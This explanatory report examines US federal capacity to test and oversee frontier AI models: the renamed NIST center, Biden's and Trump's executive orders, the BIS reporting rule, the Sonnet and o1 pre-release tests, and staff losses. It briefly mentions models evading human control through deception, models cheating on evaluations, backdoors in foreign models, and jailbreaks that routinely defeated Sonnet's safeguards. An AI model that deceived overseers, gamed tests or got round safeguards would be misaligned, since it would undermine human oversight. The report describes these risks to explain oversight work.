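# US government capacity to oversee frontier AI models: staff, expertise and preparation

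## What overseeing a frontier model takes, and which agencies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of the abilities that make these models useful also worry governments. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an extortionist. Federal law does not require developers to submit a new model for testing before they release it. The government has mostly relied on voluntary access agreements, which developers may decline or leave without legal penalty, and on one small testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The office has had three names, so this report calls it the center. The main exception to the voluntary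 approach came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models.

To oversee the release of a new frontier model, officials have to learn that the model exists, get access to it, test it, interpret the results, decide whether release is acceptable, enforce that decision, and check afterwards whether it was right. Each step depends on the ones before it, so weaknesses compound. As an illustration, if each of the seven steps had a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, all seven would succeed less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A large investment in one step can therefore achieve very little if the others remain weak.

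### From notice to follow-up

In the United States, developers choose whether to notify the government about a model before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold applied by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Overseeing foreign companies' models is harder still. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anybody can download and run. The center's assessment, listed by NIST, came after the release. An assessment at that stage can warn American users about a model but can't affect whether it is released.

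Once officials know about a model, they need pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission for others to test it before release. Testers who can use a model only with its finished safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks) learn how well those safeguards hold. To learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, they need a version without them. Executive Order 14409 provides for access of up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cautions that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that federal systems holding sensitive model details would attract attackers. Requesting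 access therefore increases risk if the government cannot protect what it receives.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Good evaluations require computing power, tests prepared in advance, and people who know the dangerous subject as well as they know machine learning. One basic measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft, open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Testers also have to watch for cheating, because a model that gets hold of the answers will score well regardless of its skill at the task. The center has published research on this problem.

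Someone then has to interpret the results. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 hacking tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of the work in question, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. If officials had set a threshold of 65 percent, the test would not show whether the model had crossed it. In AI 800-3, NIST's researchers argue that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyze such results. Statistics cannot determine whether success on the test would carry over to a real attack on a defended network. Officials without anyone able to make that judgment can misread an accurate score.

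A decision about a model needs someone responsible for making it and a criterion set before the test results come in. Without that criterion, the same score can justify approval one month and refusal the next, and the developer cannot tell what to fix. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides which models count as covered, but this only determines which models the early-access arrangements apply to. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so it gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

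Enforcement therefore has to come from some other law, and it has to happen in time. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after the first few thousand downloads. The government can act usefully on open-weight models only before release, so it again depends on early notice.

Follow-up is easy to neglect because it begins after the pressure has eased, but without it a mistake at any earlier step can go unnoticed until it does harm. Developers update their models, and users find ways around safeguards or connect a model to tools that the testers never tried. Another NIST document, AI 800-4, covers current practices and open problems in monitoring after deployment. The center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI,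 which gives officials a second chance to examine some models.

### The agencies

No single agency carries out all seven steps. The center comes closest on the technical side, though neither it nor NIST is a regulator. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact for testing, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other hidden behavior.

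The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. It can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular export now needs a license. Its authority also applies inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. This can severely constrain an AI company that employs foreign engineers. BIS has more power over developers than any other agency, but it has no stated role in the review under Executive Order 14409. The order does not mention BIS and includes the Commerce Department in its frontier-model framework only through the director of NIST, in a consulting role.

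The NSA, the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and codebreaking agency, has the classified knowledge of cyberattacks that the order's benchmarking requires. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue directives that bind federal agencies but not AI developers. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury Department lead the design of the voluntary framework. Under the same order, the Treasury also leads the creation of a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches.

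Nuclear risk falls largely to the Energy Department, whose laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Only people with access to classified weapons knowledge can tell whether a model's answer on the subject is dangerous or only sounds dangerous, and the center's evaluations are unclassified. The department also has some of the world's largest supercomputers. In November 2025 Trump told the energy secretary to combine the laboratories' computers, data and scientists in a single research system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). That system is meant for scientific discovery, so the machines may not be available for testing other people's models. The frontier-model section of Executive Order 14409 does not name the department, but a national security memorandum of June 5, 2026 gives it a role, along with the Defense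 Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center, in helping industry secure data centers and advanced AI.

Two White House offices rank above these agencies but do not command them. The National Cyber Director coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, or science office, is led by the president's science adviser and advises the president on technology. The NSA director must consult the heads of both offices and CISA's director before designating a covered frontier model. The order does not list NIST among those to consult. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order also does not specify which bodies should carry out technical work such as the benchmarking, or with what resources.

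On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a new group, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members, and says the group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Neither account lists anyone from the Commerce Department, though both may be incomplete. The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government's responsibility should be. Meanwhile, it is trying to influence companies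 through existing law, as Gold reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

### Three names and a new vocabulary

The center began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). In late May 2025, officials were planning to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement kept most of its responsibilities, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said he wanted a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model, and added, "We're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,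 a notice for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

In autumn 2026 the office was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published tasks have hardly changed. The current list differs from the 2025 list, as reproduced by SSTI, mainly in using "SI" instead of "AI". Dropping "safety" from the office's name in 2025 probably meant more, because it fit a wider change in federal policy. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a shift from safety, such as building human values into a model, to security, such as protecting AI systems from attack.

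The third name follows from an order of September 29, 2026, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). In it, Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that statutes keep the old term and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

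Until Congress adopts a new definition, "superintelligence" covers exactly what "AI" did. The order borrows the statutory definition of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A program that recommends films would qualify. AI companies use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The government has not fully switched to the new term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that half of the 12 projects listed in Energy Department awards for "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. Readers of federal documents therefore cannot infer from "SI" that a system is especially powerful. They can infer this from "covered frontier model", at least for cyber capabilities,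 but the benchmarking behind that term is classified.

### Expertise, authority and influence

Which of these offices is in charge depends on whether "in charge" means having technical expertise, legal authority or influence, because an office can have one without the others. Technical expertise is the ability to find out what a model can do and explain what the finding means. Legal authority is a power, granted by law, to require or forbid something. An office has influence when decision-makers regularly act on what it tells them.

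Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the center with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But no federal official or company has a legal duty to heed the center's findings. BIS can restrict a model whether or not anyone has tested it well. The NSA has deep expertise in one field and can designate models in that field, but its designation does not stop a release.

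Influence is the hardest of the three to observe from outside, and it need not follow either of the others. The Commerce Department used its own formal authority to block the Anthropic models in June 2026, but according to Transformer, the real contest was among people the president listens to, including Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Lutnick apparently mattered less, and the center played only a minor part. Transformer's account relies on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety. But the account names the participants and gives specifics about their roles, and it is consistent with the June 2 order, which also keeps the center at a distance from the decision.

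Like the American center, the UK's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but its work feeds into regulation, it has partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. But companies choose what to put in those documents, and the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June, which weakens the comparison. NIST lists later assessments of Chinese models, so the halt either did not cover foreign models or did not last. The British institute is also much larger and better funded, so it is hard to say how much of its standing comes from access to ministers and how much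 from having more findings to offer.

Hiring more scientists would add to the center's expertise but not to its authority. A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's role into law and raise its budget somewhat. Transformer expects the bill to protect the center from a hostile administration and help it recruit, but not to change its work much.

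## What had been built by January 2025

The federal government built most of its early ability to test frontier models in less than fifteen months. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report on them. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Between those dates, officials opened the AI Safety Institute, worked with British colleagues to test two models before release, and began dividing the classified work among the agencies that hold the relevant information. They did almost all of this without a new statute, which let them start quickly but also made the work easy to undo.

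### The duty to report

Biden's order covered far more than frontier models, including workers' rights, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for the most capable models. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a company still had to report one it had trained to refuse dangerous requests.

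The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start collecting information from developers. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process from attack, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the holders guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, developers had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The order did not require them to wait for a government response before releasing a model.

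Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, so the order used computing power as a provisional trigger. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ or more operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days. At 40 percent of that speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, it would take about a month. Officials would therefore know about nearly every cluster capable of training a reportable model within weeks.

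Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The order partly addressed the problem by requiring the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions regularly. A threshold's practical advantage over a capability test is that a company can calculate before training starts whether it will cross the threshold.

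### From one survey to a proposed rule

To collect the reports, BIS issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. A single survey goes out of date quickly, so BIS published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 proposing to make reporting routine.

Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified BIS every quarter of any large training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. For example, a notice due on April 15 would have had to cover plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security and red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

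The rule's burden was modest. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It also said the threshold for models was higher than the computing used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule was mainly a way to learn about the next generation. It could have given officials notice months before a training run began, which the voluntary framework of 2026 does not guarantee.

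The proposed rule gave BIS no way to stop a training run or a release, even if a company's answers were alarming. BIS could ask more questions, and the government could decide that "action is needed". The public comment period closed on October 11, 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, so the routine reports never began.

### Whether the Defense Production Act could carry it

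The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed out a mismatch between this law and the concerns behind the order, which included algorithmic discrimination and job losses and were therefore not all obviously matters of defense.

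The objection also applies to the reporting duty on its own. The act exists so that industry can supply what the country needs in an emergency. In 2023 the government was not short of AI models, and it wanted the red-team results at least partly to learn whether the models were dangerous to the public. On this view, the president was using a law about supply to start regulating a new industry, a decision that belongs to Congress. A company that accepted quarterly questions about its safety tests might next face conditions on its products without a vote in Congress.

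In its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its authority on the Defense Production Act. The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", expressly including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, which the act defines to include homeland security. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already used AI models and would soon use more capable ones. It said the government therefore needed to know whether those models were reliable, whether an enemy could disable or steal them, and what an enemy could do with them. BIS already surveyed other industries under the same authority, and the law protected the companies' confidential information.

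BIS has the stronger argument on the survey itself. The statute plainly allows the government to ask questions, and the answers would have been useful for defense even if officials also wanted them for other reasons. A permanent duty to report every quarter is harder to describe as an industry study, and a court might have been more skeptical of it. No court ruled on the survey or the reporting duty before the order was revoked. In any case, officials who wanted the power to block models would have needed a different legal basis, because the authority to collect information would have been a poor one.

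### The AI Safety Institute

Reports from companies are of limited use to a government that can't check them. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (NIST 2024). The executive order had told NIST to write guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, but it did not create the institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST.

The institute's top leaders were appointed in February 2024 and its strategic plan dates from May, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, had led NIST's earlier work on managing AI risks. In April the institute added Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. He had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback and had founded a research group that tested models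 for dangerous abilities, so at least one of the institute's leaders could argue with the companies' scientists as an equal.

The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had little money. The spending law that Congress passed in March 2024 let NIST use up to $10 million for it. The Biden administration's budget request for fiscal year 2025 asked for about $48 million more for the institute and related AI research. By January 2025, Congress had not passed a full-year budget and was funding the government through temporary extensions, which generally hold agencies to the previous year's level. The institute was therefore running its first tests of frontier models with much less money than the administration had requested.

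On July 26, 2024, the order's 270-day deadline, NIST released a draft called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It offers developers guidelines for managing risks to national security, the economy and public health. The order tied companies' red-team reports to NIST's guidance, so final guidance of this kind could have given the reports a common basis and made companies' results easier to compare. The guidance was still a draft in January 2025.

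The institute also needed models to test, and on August 29, 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working with its British counterpart, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute had no power to demand access, and the companies got free expert feedback in return for granting it. NIST announced no minimum testing period and no right to postpone a release.

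### Two tests before release

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, less than eight weeks after signing. The American and British institutes had tested it beforehand and shared their initial findings with the company. They published their results on November 19, four weeks after the release. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the institutes published the results of their joint test of it on December 18.

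The Sonnet test covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 test covered all of these except safeguards. In both, the institutes ran separate tests and compared the new model with models already available to see how much it added. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They compared o1 with those three and the upgraded Sonnet. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

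| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

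Neither model showed a large increase in dangerous abilities. Both failed most tasks at the "apprentice" level of the British scale, which corresponds to one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity. The clearest gain was on the American hacking challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

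In biology, the American testers used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet generally did worse than human experts. With bioinformatics software, it outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The same kind of software also improved o1's performance. This was useful for anyone setting a threshold, because testing the models alone would have understated what a user with ordinary laboratory software could get from them. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

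The least reassuring result was how easily testers got past Sonnet's safeguards. American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers, who also had their own jailbreaks, routinely succeeded. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers may have further protections against misuse. The damage Sonnet could do without safeguards was also limited, because its hacking skills were those of a weak apprentice. The same finding about a much more capable model would be a reason to consider delaying its release, but the agreements gave the American institute no way to require a delay.

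### How much the scores could support

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They said only that they had access for a "limited period". Users would have much longer to find better techniques, so the tests probably understated what the model could do and how thoroughly people could defeat its safeguards. The testers also spent far less on each task than hiring a human to do it would cost, though a determined attacker might spend more.

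Time was a particular problem with o1. The version that the institutes received often made mistakes when using software tools or formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers adjusted their prompts, ran the full set of tests, fixed what remaining problems they could and ran everything again. They still cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The British institute concluded that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. Most of its cyber tasks were at the two lowest levels of difficulty. Only two required an expert, and none represented the work of a government's hackers. The tasks were adequate for the models of 2024, but if a model had solved them all, the testers couldn't have told how much more it could do.

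Small samples also made the scores imprecise. The American institute put the standard error of o1's 45 percent score on 40 hacking challenges at eight percentage points. That score counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Averaged over single attempts, o1 solved about 35 percent. The ten-attempt score may be the fairer measure of a threat, because an attacker can usually try again.

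The British cyber scores changed more between the two reports than most of the models differed from each other. The upgraded Sonnet solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level tasks in November and 46 percent in December, in a set with the same number of public and private challenges. Changes to the testing software, a different scoring method or luck on a handful of tasks could each explain the increase. The o1 report also gives two figures for o1 on these tasks, 46 percent in a summary and 36 percent in the detailed results. NIST's own summary uses the lower one. A reader could conclude that o1 had tied with Sonnet or fallen ten points behind, depending on which figure they used. These inconsistencies mattered little while no decisions depended on the scores, but an official could not have defended using such imprecise scores to block a product.

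The institutes were also learning to work together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They knew the benchmarks were probably too easy, but NIST explained that the purpose was to learn how to carry out a joint test. Technical staff met every week to compare results.

### Bringing in the agencies with the secrets

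The institute's own staff could not cover every danger. For o1, specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's hacking attempts and judged how realistic and difficult the tasks were. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

By then the institute had set up a standing arrangement for this kind of help. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the institute, on November 20, 2024. The first members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest (PNNL 2024); the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new tests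 and carry out joint assessments in fields from nuclear security to conventional weapons. The task force continued under the next administration and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

In a national security memorandum on October 24, 2024, Biden made the institute the main point of contact for developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The Energy Department led on nuclear risks, and other agencies handled classified testing in their own fields. Any agency that tested a model had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

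| Lead | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Be able to run rapid classified tests of models' help with cyberattacks | February 21, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Seek to be able to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks | February 21, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
| Energy Department | Complete its first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
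| Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats | May 22, 2025 |

This division of labor was sensible because it left secrets with the agencies that already held them and gave companies one office to talk to. But it came so late that every deadline in the testing part of the memorandum fell after the inauguration on January 20, 2025, when the outgoing officials who had designed the system could no longer make anyone finish it.

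The nuclear part was the most detailed. The Energy Department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, with secure ways to transfer companies' models into them. Its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test each model as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after modifications that might draw out more of its capabilities. It had to finish the first evaluation within 30 days of receiving the model at the appropriate classification level. The department would report to the president at least once a year and recommend any corrective action.

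Anthropic told Axios in November 2024 that specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April, in a top-secret environment, to see whether it could and would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The detailed findings were secret, so outsiders can't judge how good the test was. But publishing any questions that drew out dangerous knowledge would show others how to get it.

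### The hiring drive

The order also began a government-wide effort to recruit AI specialists. Officials had complained of a shortage for years. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites a national commission that described an "alarming talent deficit" in 2021 and a former White House technology official who blamed the shortage on much higher wages at private laboratories.

Agencies had hired more than 150 people by April 2024 and planned to hire over 500 more in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov's *Here’s how the government’s AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). The number hired passed 200 by July and was over 250 by the autumn, the latter according to the federal personnel office, OPM (2024). OPM had also given agencies more flexible rules for hiring AI staff.

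Few of these people were likely to be testing frontier models. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) listed examples of their work, such as using AI to speed up permits, advising on federal AI investments, and writing policy for the government's own use of AI. One group joined a Homeland Security "AI Corps". These jobs were useful, and someone who understands machine learning can sometimes move between them and testing. But designing a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons takes rarer skills than buying software well, so the total of 250 is almost no guide to how many people in government could do it. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) calls for the same caution. In it, officials reported finishing on schedule every task due in the order's first year, more than a hundred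 in all, but many of those tasks were to publish a document or start a program.

### What was missing, and what Trump revoked

By January 2025, the government had a testing institute with access to new models from two leading companies, and it had used that access twice. No law established the institute. Congress was still working on bills to do so in November 2024, but none had passed by the time Biden left office. A commerce secretary could therefore rename, redirect or close the institute, and its budget was negotiated each year.

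No one in the testing system could delay a release. The reporting duty only required companies to provide information, the agreements were voluntary, and the institutes said they did not judge whether a model was fit to release. This was partly deliberate. Companies were more willing to share unfinished models with scientists who had no power to punish them, and in 2024 the tests were too immature to support a binding decision. The arrangement worked as long as the models posed limited danger and the companies wanted to cooperate.

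Officials also had no settled plan for a dangerous result. Under the October memorandum, if an agency found that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommendations. It also had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year. The memorandum set no score that would count as dangerous, named nobody to decide what to do if a company ignored the advice, and gave no timetable for an urgent case. Officials could have improvised, and a White House warning might well have stopped a company, but they had not agreed in advance on what would justify one.

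Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, as the Congressional Research Service confirms. Some accounts instead attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. That order set a new AI policy and directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

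The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers, which was the reason for the unfinished BIS rule. BIS kept its general authority to survey industries under the Defense Production Act, so it could still have asked the same questions if a new commerce secretary had wanted it to. The institute, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the TRAINS task force and the October memorandum did not depend on the revoked order and remained in place. The institute also kept its staff until February, when resignations and the threat of mass firings at NIST began to reduce their number.

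## Staff losses and leadership turnover since 2025

The AI Safety Institute kept testing models under a new name after February 2025, when the Trump administration seemed likely to destroy it within weeks by firing its newest employees. NIST dismissed far fewer people than the press expected. NIST and its partner agencies lost more people to resignations and retirements over the following months, and a hiring freeze kept them from replacing most of those who left. In 2026, the renamed institute lost two directors in about three months.

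### The February forecasts and the March firings

On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and most of the staff who ran semiconductor programs under the CHIPS and Science Act. Axios concluded that this left the institute "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, was more cautious. It reported that some employees had received verbal notice that day, but that officials had not settled the final number and the institute's staff "could" face cuts. Dismissing 497 people would have removed about one in seven of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

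On March 3, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, who are federal workers recently hired or promoted and have weaker protection against dismissal. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of the 73 worked in the CHIPS offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gives the same two numbers but says NIST hired the 42 under provisions meant for scientists, engineers and other professionals, so the two outlets may not have meant the same thing by "technical". Neither outlet reports how many of the dismissed employees worked at the institute. At most 31 did, because the other 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and if Axios is right, none were scientists who tested models.

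Neither outlet explained why the number fell from 497 to 73. One possible reason is a recent ruling by a federal court in California that the federal personnel office, OPM, had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. OPM then changed its guidance to say that it was not requiring dismissals. The ruling dealt with agencies other than NIST, so NIST could still have gone ahead with the dismissals, and officials may have decided to keep the scientists.

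Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees they had fired, until higher courts suspended the orders, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. A court eventually ruled the firings illegal but did not require agencies to reinstate many of the dismissed employees, Zhang reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (2026).

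More than 700 people left NIST in 2025 and its workforce shrank by 17 percent, according to OPM data that Zhang analyzed. About 80 of them took deferred resignation, a buyout that let them give up their jobs but keep their pay until the end of September, or December if they were retiring. NIST completed no formal layoffs. The March firings and the buyouts together account for only about 150 departures, so more than 500 people must have left in other ways, such as ordinary resignation, retirement or the end of a temporary appointment. The data don't show how many of them would have left anyway.

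In a normal year, new hires would have made up much of the loss. But the administration froze federal hiring in January 2025 and later extended the freeze indefinitely, exempting some work, including national security. The Commerce Department hired 435 people into professional jobs, the category that includes scientists and engineers, in the first three months of 2025. It hired no more than ten in the next three months, according to GAO figures.

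### Why a new office was so exposed

Probation generally lasts one or two years and applies to new supervisors as well as new employees. Under the rules until June 2025, workers fired during probation had very limited rights of appeal. Agencies must follow a slow procedure to lay off permanent staff, and it favors people with long service. Firing probationary staff avoids that procedure, so it was the quickest way to cut staff, regardless of what work they did.

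Firing every probationary employee could have closed the AI Safety Institute because it was so new, though most offices would have survived such a cut. In September 2024, about 16 percent of the Commerce Department's employees had not yet completed the service that makes an appointment permanent. The institute had appointed its top leaders only in February 2024, and most of its staff were still on probation a year later, according to *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025). Anyone who joined in April 2024, as Paul Christiano did, could not have finished even a one-year probationary period by March 3, 2025.

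Recent hires were also the people the institute most needed to keep. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, pointed out in *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector. Someone who worked at a leading AI company in 2023 knows how such companies build and test their models, which a long career in measurement science does not teach. Such people also find other jobs easily, so the threat of dismissal alone could drive them out. Axios doubted that dismissed science and technology staff would be keen to return, given the demand for their skills in industry.

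Frazier, writing before the firings, expected them to discourage new recruits too. He also considered the counterargument that removing staff who were cautious about AI would help the administration speed up progress. He replied that NIST carries out AI policies set by others and would need its experts for a policy of rapid growth as well. This is a good reply, but he weakened his case by treating the roughly 500 people on the list as AI experts, when many of them worked on semiconductor programs.

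### How many people the center has

It is hard to establish how far the institute shrank in the end. GAO's tables give separate figures for three parts of the Commerce Department (the oceans and weather agency, the patent office and the Census Bureau) but not for NIST, and Zhang's figures cover NIST as a whole. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026, calls the center "tiny" and mentions departures but doesn't give a number. In July 2026 the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the center, according to Transformer.

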